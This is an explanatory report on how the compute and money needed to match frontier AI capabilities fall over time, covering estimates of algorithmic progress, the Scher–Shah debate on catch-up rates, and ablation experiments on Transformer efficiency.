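# The falling cost of matching frontier AI and how long a lead lasts

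## Why the cost of a given AI capability falls

Developers train an AI model by running many examples through a program that adjusts its own parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its answers improve. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on expensive chips, so the first system to reach some ability tends to cost a lot. Later systems reach the same ability for less, sometimes far less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of image classifiers, programs that sort photographs by what is in them. Training one to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

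Language models have followed a similar path. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing. Pilz and colleagues note that by 2022 another company, Mosaic, claimed it could match GPT-3 for about a tenth of that sum. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 took. That count reflects bigger budgets as well as cheaper training.

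The leader is the developer that reaches a given level of capability first, and followers are developers that reach it later. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Falling costs help followers reach the leader's past level, but it is harder to say whether they help followers catch up with its current one.

### Compute, efficiency and price

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

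Measuring how far a cost has fallen requires a fixed capability level, meaning a set score or ability, such as 93% on ImageNet or GPT-4's results on a group of tests. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the answer may depend on which test one picks. Pilz and colleagues also separate performance, a measured number such as a model's error on a set of test data, from capability, the problems that the model can solve in the real world. Performance rises continuously, while a capability can appear abruptly. The $5 classifier shows that one score became cheap to reach, which is weaker evidence that the other things one might want an image classifier to do became cheap too.

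Algorithmic efficiency refers to how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that better image-classification algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because cleaner or better-chosen training data also reduces the compute needed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data may account for most of the gain in efficiency.

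Researchers often combine compute and efficiency into one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. For example, a training run of 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's counts as 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP, because last year's methods would have needed that many FLOP for the same result.

The cost of a level is then a product:

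*cost of a level = FLOP needed to reach it × price per FLOP*

Pilz and colleagues derive performance from investment. An investment *i* buys *b* = *f_h*(*i*) operations, where *f_h* represents the price performance of hardware. Those operations yield performance *p* = *f_a*(*b*), where *f_a* represents algorithmic efficiency. Performance is therefore *p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)), and both functions improve over time. Solving for the investment needed to reach a fixed *p* gives the product above.

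The cost of reaching a given level is the FLOP needed times the price per FLOP, so the yearly declines in the two multiply. If the FLOP needed fall threefold each year and the price per FLOP falls by a factor of 1.5, the cost falls 4.5-fold a year. The threefold decline is a round number for illustration; Epoch AI found published estimates from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The factor of 1.5 is close to the 49% yearly growth in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives for the years since 2023. At these rates, a level that costs $100 million today would cost $22 million in a year, $4.9 million in two years and $1.1 million in three. Cheaper chips alone would leave it at about $30 million after three years, and better methods alone at $3.7 million.

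The ImageNet case provides a check on this arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute needed for 93% accuracy halved every nine months and that hardware price performance doubled about every two years. Over four years, that means roughly 40 times less compute at a quarter of the price per unit, or a 160-fold fall in cost. The recorded fall, from over $1,000 to $5, is at least 200-fold, which is close given that the two trends come from separate datasets.

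But the product covers only one training run, which is a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs in a 2024 Epoch AI study, hardware for 47–67% and energy for a few per cent. A follower who has to repeat all the experiments therefore saves much less than the falling price of the run suggests, though one who already knows what works may save more.

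### The same improvement, twice

AI performance rises with investment, and an improvement in chips or methods shifts the whole curve. Pilz and colleagues name two effects of this shift. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so poorer actors can reach a level that others reached earlier. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which lets rich actors reach a new level. The same improvement can produce both effects. For example, a better algorithm that lets a university afford GPT-3's level of performance can also be used in the leader's next training run.

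In an invented example, three developers have $100 million, $10 million and $1 million a year to spend on a training run, and training becomes 4.5 times as cost-efficient each year, as above. One capability would cost $300 million with the chips and methods of year 0, so none of them can afford it at the start. The table shows what each budget is worth in year-0 terms, in millions of dollars.

| Year | $100 million budget | $10 million budget | $1 million budget |
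|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | **450** | 45 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2,025 | 203 | 20 |
| 3 | 9,113 | **911** | 91 |
| 4 | 41,006 | 4,101 | **410** |

The bold figures mark the year in which each developer passes 300. All three developers eventually do, including the smallest, whose $1 million budget would have seemed far too small in year 0. But in every row, the largest developer has ten times the effective resources of the middle one. By the time the smallest developer passes 300, the largest has more than a hundred times the resources the capability required.

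Pilz and colleagues conclude from this that large investors keep discovering new capabilities first, even as old ones spread. Their example is GPT-4, which used a record amount of compute and showed abilities in mathematical reasoning and coding that earlier models had not. When an ability appears abruptly at some level of performance, the leader may be the only one selling it for a while.

Pilz and colleagues base their argument on simplifying assumptions, which they later relax. They assume that budgets stay constant, that every developer gets the same improvements at the same time, and that developers use only models they train themselves. The assumption of equal access to improvements was already weak in 2023. OpenAI had published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. A method that one company keeps secret produces a performance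 effect there but no access effect elsewhere, at least until it leaks or someone rediscovers it. But a leader that sells access to its model or publishes the parameters makes its capability available to people who could never have paid for the training run.

A widely known method may still help some developers more than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the efficiency gain from an algorithm depended on the scale of the training run. The largest contributor, the switch to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), saved proportionally more compute in larger runs. If this holds generally, a published algorithm can widen the gap between rich and poor developers even as it helps both.

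### When the leader runs out of room

Pilz and colleagues' model includes an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. A leader who doubles the compute behind such a system gains almost nothing, while the cost of reaching 99% keeps falling for everyone else. The access effect continues but the performance effect fades, so followers narrow the gap.

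A ceiling on performance can be technical, when the model has extracted everything its data contain about the task, or practical, when further improvement has no use. For example, a voice interface that only needs to recognise a fixed set of commands gains nothing from recognising rare words better. Steeply diminishing returns have much the same effect without a hard limit, because each extra unit of effective compute improves the leader's performance less.

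The exception probably covers many narrow products but has little bearing on general-purpose models. Pilz and colleagues cite work that found a technical ceiling only in a toy experiment, with most applications still far from one. Equal performance also doesn't always end a commercial lead. A company that has built its model into a popular search engine or office suite can keep customers who would find switching a nuisance. In a contest such as algorithmic trading, where the gain comes from beating an opponent, a very small edge can be worth a great deal.

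### Two rates and two distances

Writers often use "algorithmic progress" to mean different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) summarised in December 2025, distinguishes two meanings. Catch-up progress is the factor by which the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls each year. Frontier progress is the increase in the best attainable capability that comes from better methods, for a given path of compute over time.

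Catch-up progress is fairly easy to measure from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on how well older methods would have performed at today's scale, and nobody in 2012, for example, built a model that large. Researchers instead train families of small models with old and new methods and extrapolate to larger scales, so the accuracy of their estimates depends on the extrapolation.

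Catch-up and frontier progress need not happen at the same rate. A follower can train on text written by the leader's model, and knows from the leader's success that the capability is possible. Both advantages help followers catch up without moving the frontier. On the other hand, if extra compute yields little at the frontier, better methods become especially valuable there, because the alternative is a vast increase in budget. A very high figure for catch-up progress, such as the one in the post's title, is therefore not enough to tell how fast the leader is moving.

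The distance between developers can also mean two different things. Follower lag is how long after the leader a follower reaches the same level, while capability gap is the difference in capability on one date. Epoch AI gives both for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, and by 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

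The gap in months is shorter than the gap in points and the frontier's average speed would imply. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the recent frontier, 8 points should take seven months, not four. Perhaps the frontier moved faster than average this year, or perhaps it moves in jumps, so that right after a big release the gap in points is wide even though the previous best model is only weeks old.

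This kind of lag is also backward-looking, since it measures how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 distinguishes it from the catch-up time, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. Estimating the catch-up time requires forecasting the follower's compute, talent and methods, so most published "gaps" are backward-looking. A follower four months behind on that measure could need a year to reach today's frontier if it is short of compute.

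### Old levels get cheaper, the frontier gets dearer

Training the newest models costs more each year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls. Epoch AI's latest estimates are that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Since cost equals compute times the price per FLOP, these rates imply that the price per FLOP is falling by a factor of about 1.4 a year, close to the 1.49 that Epoch AI measures directly for chips.

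*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) quotes growth in frontier training costs of 2.4 times a year since 2016. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost about $100 million three years later. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected developers to spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run in 2024.

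Public estimates since then show slower growth. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about a doubling each year for a little over three years, whereas growth of 3.5-fold a year would have produced a more than sixtyfold increase. Either growth has slowed or the biggest runs are missing from the data, and it is hard to tell which because developers don't disclose their compute figures. A slowdown would not be surprising, because Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs and expects run length to reach its economic limit of around nine months in about 2027.

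Total budgets, by contrast, have risen steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Not all of that went on training, but it gives an idea of the spending a follower has to compete with. If the $100 million developer in the table raised its spending 3.5-fold a year while the others stood still, its tenfold advantage would be 35-fold after one year and over 120-fold after two. The others would still reach the old capability on the same dates, but the leader would be much further ahead by then.

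Woodward and Rogoyski, writing about governments that want their own AI systems, say that a determined state can always build last year's model. Whether that model is good enough depends on what the state wants it for. In cyber security, which is their subject, much routine defensive work does not need a frontier model, but an attacker may have something newer.

Catching up can become cheaper without shortening the leader's advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that if a new technique helps both sides equally, a tenfold difference in compute stays tenfold. For efficiency alone to shrink the lead, followers must gain something that the leader does not. The obvious ways are to copy the leader's methods and train on its models' outputs, but the gains must outweigh the leader's bigger budget and whatever it has kept secret.

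## Estimates from past models: training compute for a fixed score

Most estimates of catch-up progress are based on data from past models. For language models, the central estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and some of the individual results behind them are too extreme to believe. Much of the variation comes from differences in method.

The simpler method is line fitting. An analyst lists every model that has reached a chosen score, with its release date and training compute, and keeps only the models that took less compute than any before them. The analyst then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. If the line drops by 1.2 powers of ten a year, the compute needed for that score is falling about 16-fold a year.

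The alternative is to fit a statistical model to the whole dataset. Researchers write an equation for how capability depends on compute and time, find the constants that best match the data, and calculate how much extra compute would raise capability as much as a year of progress does. This lets them use every AI model in the dataset, not just the ones that set records, but the estimate will be wrong if the equation is wrong.

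### From AlexNet to language models

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) applied line fitting to image classifiers. It measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that set off the boom in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet pictures. Hernandez and Brown retrained later designs, mostly from open-source code, and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy. The best design of 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the pictures and each pass took half the operations. The compute needed halved every 16 months, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year.

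Even in this simple case, the result depends on training choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for shrinking the newer models' parameter updates during training. This often made the newer designs look two to four times more efficient, with little effect on their final accuracy.

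For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mainly on published results. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. The measure of performance was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word. They started from an existing formula:

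*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training data. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset were, and the other letters are constants to estimate. To model progress, they assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of data more effective by a constant percentage every year. A model with *N* parameters in year *Y* then performs like an older one with *N* × exp(α′(*Y* − *Y*₀)) parameters, where *Y*₀ is a reference year and α′ the rate of improvement. *D* is multiplied by a similar factor. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the rates of improvement for parameters and data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

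On this model, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which people usually round to 3. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data and got 1.5- to 64-fold a year. The estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

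A gain of 3-fold a year compounds to about 22,000-fold over nine years, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain nearly that large. They also warn that developers adopted better methods and bigger training runs at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of the two lowered the loss.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this estimate with two similar ones, Dario Amodei's guess of about 4-fold a year and another group's figure of about 3-fold, derived from the prices of running models. Their agreement gives the estimate only limited support, because the first is based on pre-training loss, the second on an executive's impression and the third on running costs.

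### Do all developers have the same methods?

The equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that some developers are clearly better than others, and that the quality of their methods may affect how much data and compute they use. If developers with better methods also tend to use larger datasets, the fit attributes gains from methods to data and underestimates the rate of progress. If they tend to use smaller datasets, the fit overestimates it. In Whitfill's simulation, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between method quality and dataset size was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

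Some evidence suggests that the 3-fold figure is too high. In experiments that hold methods fixed, β, the exponent for how much extra data helps, is around 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress in using data is calculated by dividing by β, so the low value inflates it, by a factor of around nine on a first pass. This factor applies to the growth rate, not the yearly multiple, so if the same correction held for the whole estimate, 3-fold a year would shrink to about 1.13-fold. But Whitfill considers the factor of nine very rough, because the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their dataset.

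A comparison of two OpenAI models makes a rate that low hard to believe. gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. Epoch AI used the relation between compute and MMLU scores among other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, and arrived at a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. At 1.13-fold a year, five years of progress would be worth less than a doubling of compute. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models and one exam, and gpt-oss-20b also benefits from training to reason before it answers.

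### One scale for many tests

Predicting Wikipedia text is very different from what people now use these models for, and newer tests tend to become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got around this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining many tests into one scale. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the test's difficulty. They estimated both from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different units.

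With capability as a single number, they could relate it to training compute:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

*C* is the model's capability and *F* its training compute in FLOP. The constant *k* is the capability gained per unit increase in log compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed *C* falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*).

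Estimating *k* requires models that differ in compute but not in methods. Three families had enough data, all open-weight models from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable of the other models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The main estimate is therefore exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year.

Because *k* is inside the exponential, small differences in it change the estimate a lot. Llama gives a *k* of 0.18 and an estimate of 5-fold a year, Llama 2 gives 0.20 and 4-fold, and Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. A low *k* means that extra compute improves capability only a little, so the equation attributes more of the improvement to better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much, and kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. With the uncertainty in each family included,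 the estimates range from 1- to 50-fold a year.

They also tried several variations:

| Approach | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *k* from the three Llama families, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Same *k*, models with the best methods at each date | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| *k* from all models with known compute, most capable models | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
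| Line fitting, in ten ranges of capability | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

The 2.7-fold estimate is probably too low. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a single fit to all models attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from methods. This correlation also makes it hard to separate the two effects in the regression. All the variations that use the equation also assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cast doubt on this.

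Ho, Denain and colleagues put line fitting in an appendix because they considered it quite unreliable. The method's ten results were 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400.

### Scher's case for a faster rate

Aaron Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, thought the appendix contained the better method because the main estimate gets its *k* from only twelve models, while line fitting could use more. He also objected to leaving out models trained on the outputs of stronger ones. Followers will use whatever help they can get, so estimates of catch-up progress should include these models.

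Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At the time, the index was an average of ten tests. His data run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to September 2025. He fitted a separate line for each score that was a multiple of five.

| Score level | Models at or above it | Record-setters | Yearly fall in compute | Scher's weight |
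|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16-fold | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70-fold | 5 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11-fold | 8 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9-fold | 9 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210-fold | 9 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26-fold | 8 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000-fold | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2-fold | 0 |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 11-fold | 0 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 6-fold | 0 |

The median is 16-fold a year, so the compute needed halves about every three months. Scher also averaged the slopes using his own weights, which favour levels with many record-setters, and got 57-fold. Much of the difference comes from the 45-point level, without which the weighted average would be about 25-fold.

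xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matched it with much less compute. Line fitting treats the difference as a week of progress, although nobody had improved the state of the art tenfold in a week. Ho, Denain and colleagues ran into the same problem with Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out about a month apart. GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute, and a fivefold reduction every month would compound to about 240 million-fold (5¹²) in a year.

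Errors in the compute estimates also distort the result more than they would distort an ordinary average, because the line is fitted only to the lowest figures. If someone badly underestimates a model's compute, that model is likely to count as a record-setter. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year, before he found mistakes in the figures for a couple of models. Most other ways of filtering the data gave him between 10- and 100-fold.

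As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which comes to about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with an allowance for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It scored higher than the older model with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eleventh of the compute. If the compute needed falls 57-fold a year, an elevenfold reduction should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend well. But he picked these two partly because both were close to the most compute-efficient models of their time, so they are not an independent test of the trend.

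Taking other evidence into account, he estimated 20-fold a year overall, with an 80% interval from 2- to 200-fold. He had previously believed the figure was 3-fold, and says he should have known that was too low because it covers only pre-training.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, thought Scher's results were mainly due to two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Both were widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so a later model could easily match their scores with less. Shah suggested separate estimates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

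Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. He pointed out that levels 30, 35 and 40 show steep falls with neither model in the data. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he thought the average had dropped a lot given that Grok 3 alone probably caused the change. He preferred the median because one outlier barely affects it.

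Even with Grok 3 removed, the data still lack some closed models. Scher said OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, plausibly with less compute, but he had no good compute estimate for it. With o1 in the data, the line at that level would start lower and fall less steeply. Shah expected missing closed models to bias the estimate downwards more often than upwards, presumably because some of them would have set records.

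His other main objection was that the method seemed too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much. Its results ranged from 1.15-fold to over 19,000-fold a year, and reached the quadrillions when Scher included the least certain compute figures. Scher agreed that nobody should trust any particular number from it, but most of the results were still well above 3-fold a year.

By the end their views were close. Shah also thought 3-fold was too low for catch-up progress. He found 16- to 26-fold a reasonable estimate, if perhaps slightly high, of the fall in training compute needed to reach a given test score, but he didn't think all of that fall was progress.

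### The forecasts for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher and Shah then each forecast the least training compute that would be enough to reach 65 a year later. Scher's forecast was about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah's was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 12.7-fold reduction, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

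The deadline has passed, but the current leaderboard can't show whether either forecast was right. Both men meant a score of 65 on the index as it stood in 2025, and Artificial Analysis changes the tests in it over time, as Scher had expected. To judge either forecast, someone would have to run DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the newer candidates on the same version of the index, and find a reliable compute figure for the matching model that took the least compute to train.

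Even a clean result might not show whether Shah or Scher had the better view, because their central figures differ by a factor of only 1.6. It could be a better test of the old estimate of a 3-fold fall, which would leave the requirement at about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is outside Shah's interval but inside Scher's much wider one.

Anson Ho, lead author on both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone paper, gave his best guess in a 2026 post for Epoch AI. He estimated that the training compute needed for a fixed score falls about 10-fold a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval from 2- to 50-fold. He added that his numbers might change from day to day. His guess, Shah's forecast and Scher's overall view all fall between 10- and 20-fold, but they draw on much of the same data, including Epoch AI's compute estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three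 separate studies would be.

### Training for the test, hidden compute and longer answers

These estimates all treat a higher score for the same recorded compute as an improvement in methods or data. But scores can also rise because a developer trains a model on material that resembles the test, or because test questions end up in the training data by accident. Later models have had more opportunity for both, which was one of Shah's reasons for thinking Scher's figures were too high.

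Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for signs of such tailoring by comparing tests on which leading developers report results with tests on which they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported tests, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A difference of that size would still matter for catch-up progress, because at their average *k* it equals the gain from doubling compute. If newer models had gained that much from tailoring and older ones nothing, a real fivefold reduction in compute would look like a tenfold one.

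The compute figures in Scher's data also generally leave out post-training, even though the scores include any gains from it. He believed that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models, but named Grok 4 as one that used a lot. If a follower uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, its true total is twice the recorded figure. Epoch AI found too little public data to estimate a trend in post-training efficiency, but cites an estimate of a tenfold efficiency gain on hard science and mathematics tests from early reasoning models, which learn in post-training to work through a problem before answering.

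Reasoning also moves some of the compute from training to use. In Scher's comparison, the newer Qwen model took an eleventh of the compute to train, but it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, while the older one wrote 8.5 million. He put the cost of running the tests at about $38 for the newer model, roughly eleven times the $3.40 for the older one.

Scher counted reasoning as progress, just like the switch to the Transformer. Shah replied that training compute used to be a good stand-in for the whole cost of a capability, but no longer is with reasoning models. Scher thought the cost of running a model hardly mattered for dangerous uses, and pointed to an experiment in which AI models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah agreed that today's tasks cost very little in absolute terms, but thought the cost matters for the most demanding work that people now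 pay AI models to do. A company that answers millions of such requests could save on training and still spend more overall.

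## Experiments on where the efficiency gains come from

Data on past models can show that a score became cheaper to reach, but not why, because developers changed their designs, datasets and budgets at the same time. To separate the effects of these changes, researchers run ablation experiments. They train a model with and without an innovation, keep everything else the same, and work out how many times as much compute the version without it would need to perform equally well. This ratio is the innovation's compute-equivalent gain. If the version with the innovation reaches a certain loss after 10^15 FLOP and the version without it needs 2 × 10^15, the gain is twofold.

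In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT allow the efficiency gain from an innovation to vary with scale. If the old method with compute *C* performs as well as the new method with *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain at that scale is *f*(*C*). Most earlier estimates assumed that *f* is constant, which would mean that a cheap test on a tiny model also gives the gain for a frontier model. If *f* rises with *C*, developers who train larger models gain more from the innovation.

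### Small gains from most innovations

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that efficiency improved roughly threefold a year, which implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain that gain. They started with a Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and swapped its components for older ones. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach.

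| Change | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent to AdamW | How training updates the parameters | 1.87-fold |
| Normalising after each block to normalising before it | How the model keeps its internal numbers in range | 1.87-fold |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | How the model keeps track of word order | 1.44-fold |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | A simple function applied inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
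| Older to newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the updates changes during training | Under 1.05-fold |

None of these gains is large, and multiplying them overstates their combined effect. When the researchers put back four old components at once (all but the optimiser), multiplying the separate results implied that the newer set would be 3.43 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Testing parts one at a time can therefore exaggerate how much each new part matters. They also found that papers introducing a method report larger gains than later papers that compare it with others. Multiplying published gains is therefore likely to overstate progress for both reasons.

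A group at the University of Chicago's XLab got a higher figure from a larger model. The group scaled GPT-2 down from 1.5 billion parameters to about 165 million and tested innovations on it (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a 3.5-fold gain. This isn't directly comparable with the MIT result, because the two groups tested different changes and because FlashAttention, a faster way to run the Transformer's central calculation, saves time and memory without reducing the number of operations.

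Josephson calls such advances compute-independent, because they help small models and keep helping as models grow. A compute-dependent advance does little for small models, or even harms them, and helps only at large scale. His example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. It brought no training gain on the small GPT-2, but memory is a serious constraint for large models, and several of them use multi-query attention. He also classes the Transformer itself as compute-dependent, with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale.

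However, his team tested only one model size and relied on published work to decide which advances depend on scale. Measuring that dependence directly requires training the same designs at several sizes.

### The Transformer's growing advantage

Before the Transformer, the leading language models used a design called long short-term memory, or LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at eight widths each. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 11.2 million. The runs used between about 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17.

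The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so its advantage grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. By contrast, a Transformer with 2017-style components improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one. The later refinements therefore seem to improve efficiency by a roughly constant factor, at least over the range tested.

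Correcting how developers divide compute between model size and data also matters more at scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to put most of it into bigger models and comparatively little into more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found in their work on the Chinchilla model that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much extra compute the older advice requires, but did not train models to measure it. They found that it requires modestly more compute for small runs and almost ten times as much at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

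The total gain over the LSTM is 21,400-fold when extrapolated to that scale, which they take as the compute frontier for 2025. The switch to the Transformer contributes 846-fold and the Chinchilla correction nearly tenfold, which leaves a factor of less than three for everything else. Because gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer accounts for 68% of the total and the two changes together for 91%. The extrapolated total for 2023 is 6,930-fold, about a third of the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain, and is equivalent to 2.23-fold a year.

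These totals depend on extending the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest Transformer run and at least six beyond the largest LSTM run. The extended curves still stop short of the frontier, because their endpoint of 2 × 10^23 FLOP comes from a trend across notable models. GPT-4 had already used more than fifty times as much compute in 2023.

The slopes might also be wrong. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might bring the curves closer together. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and note, as a precedent, that plain gradient descent performed poorly on Transformers until other researchers found settings that made it competitive. Results from earlier scaling studies also conflict. One study found that Transformers improve faster than LSTMs on speech, while studies of other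 language tasks found little difference between designs.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a different doubt, that the MIT accounting explains too much of the progress Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured. The accounting leaves out the innovations that let models handle long documents, which should have contributed some of that progress. If the items it includes already come close to the full total, some of their estimated contributions are probably too high.

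### What a small budget captures

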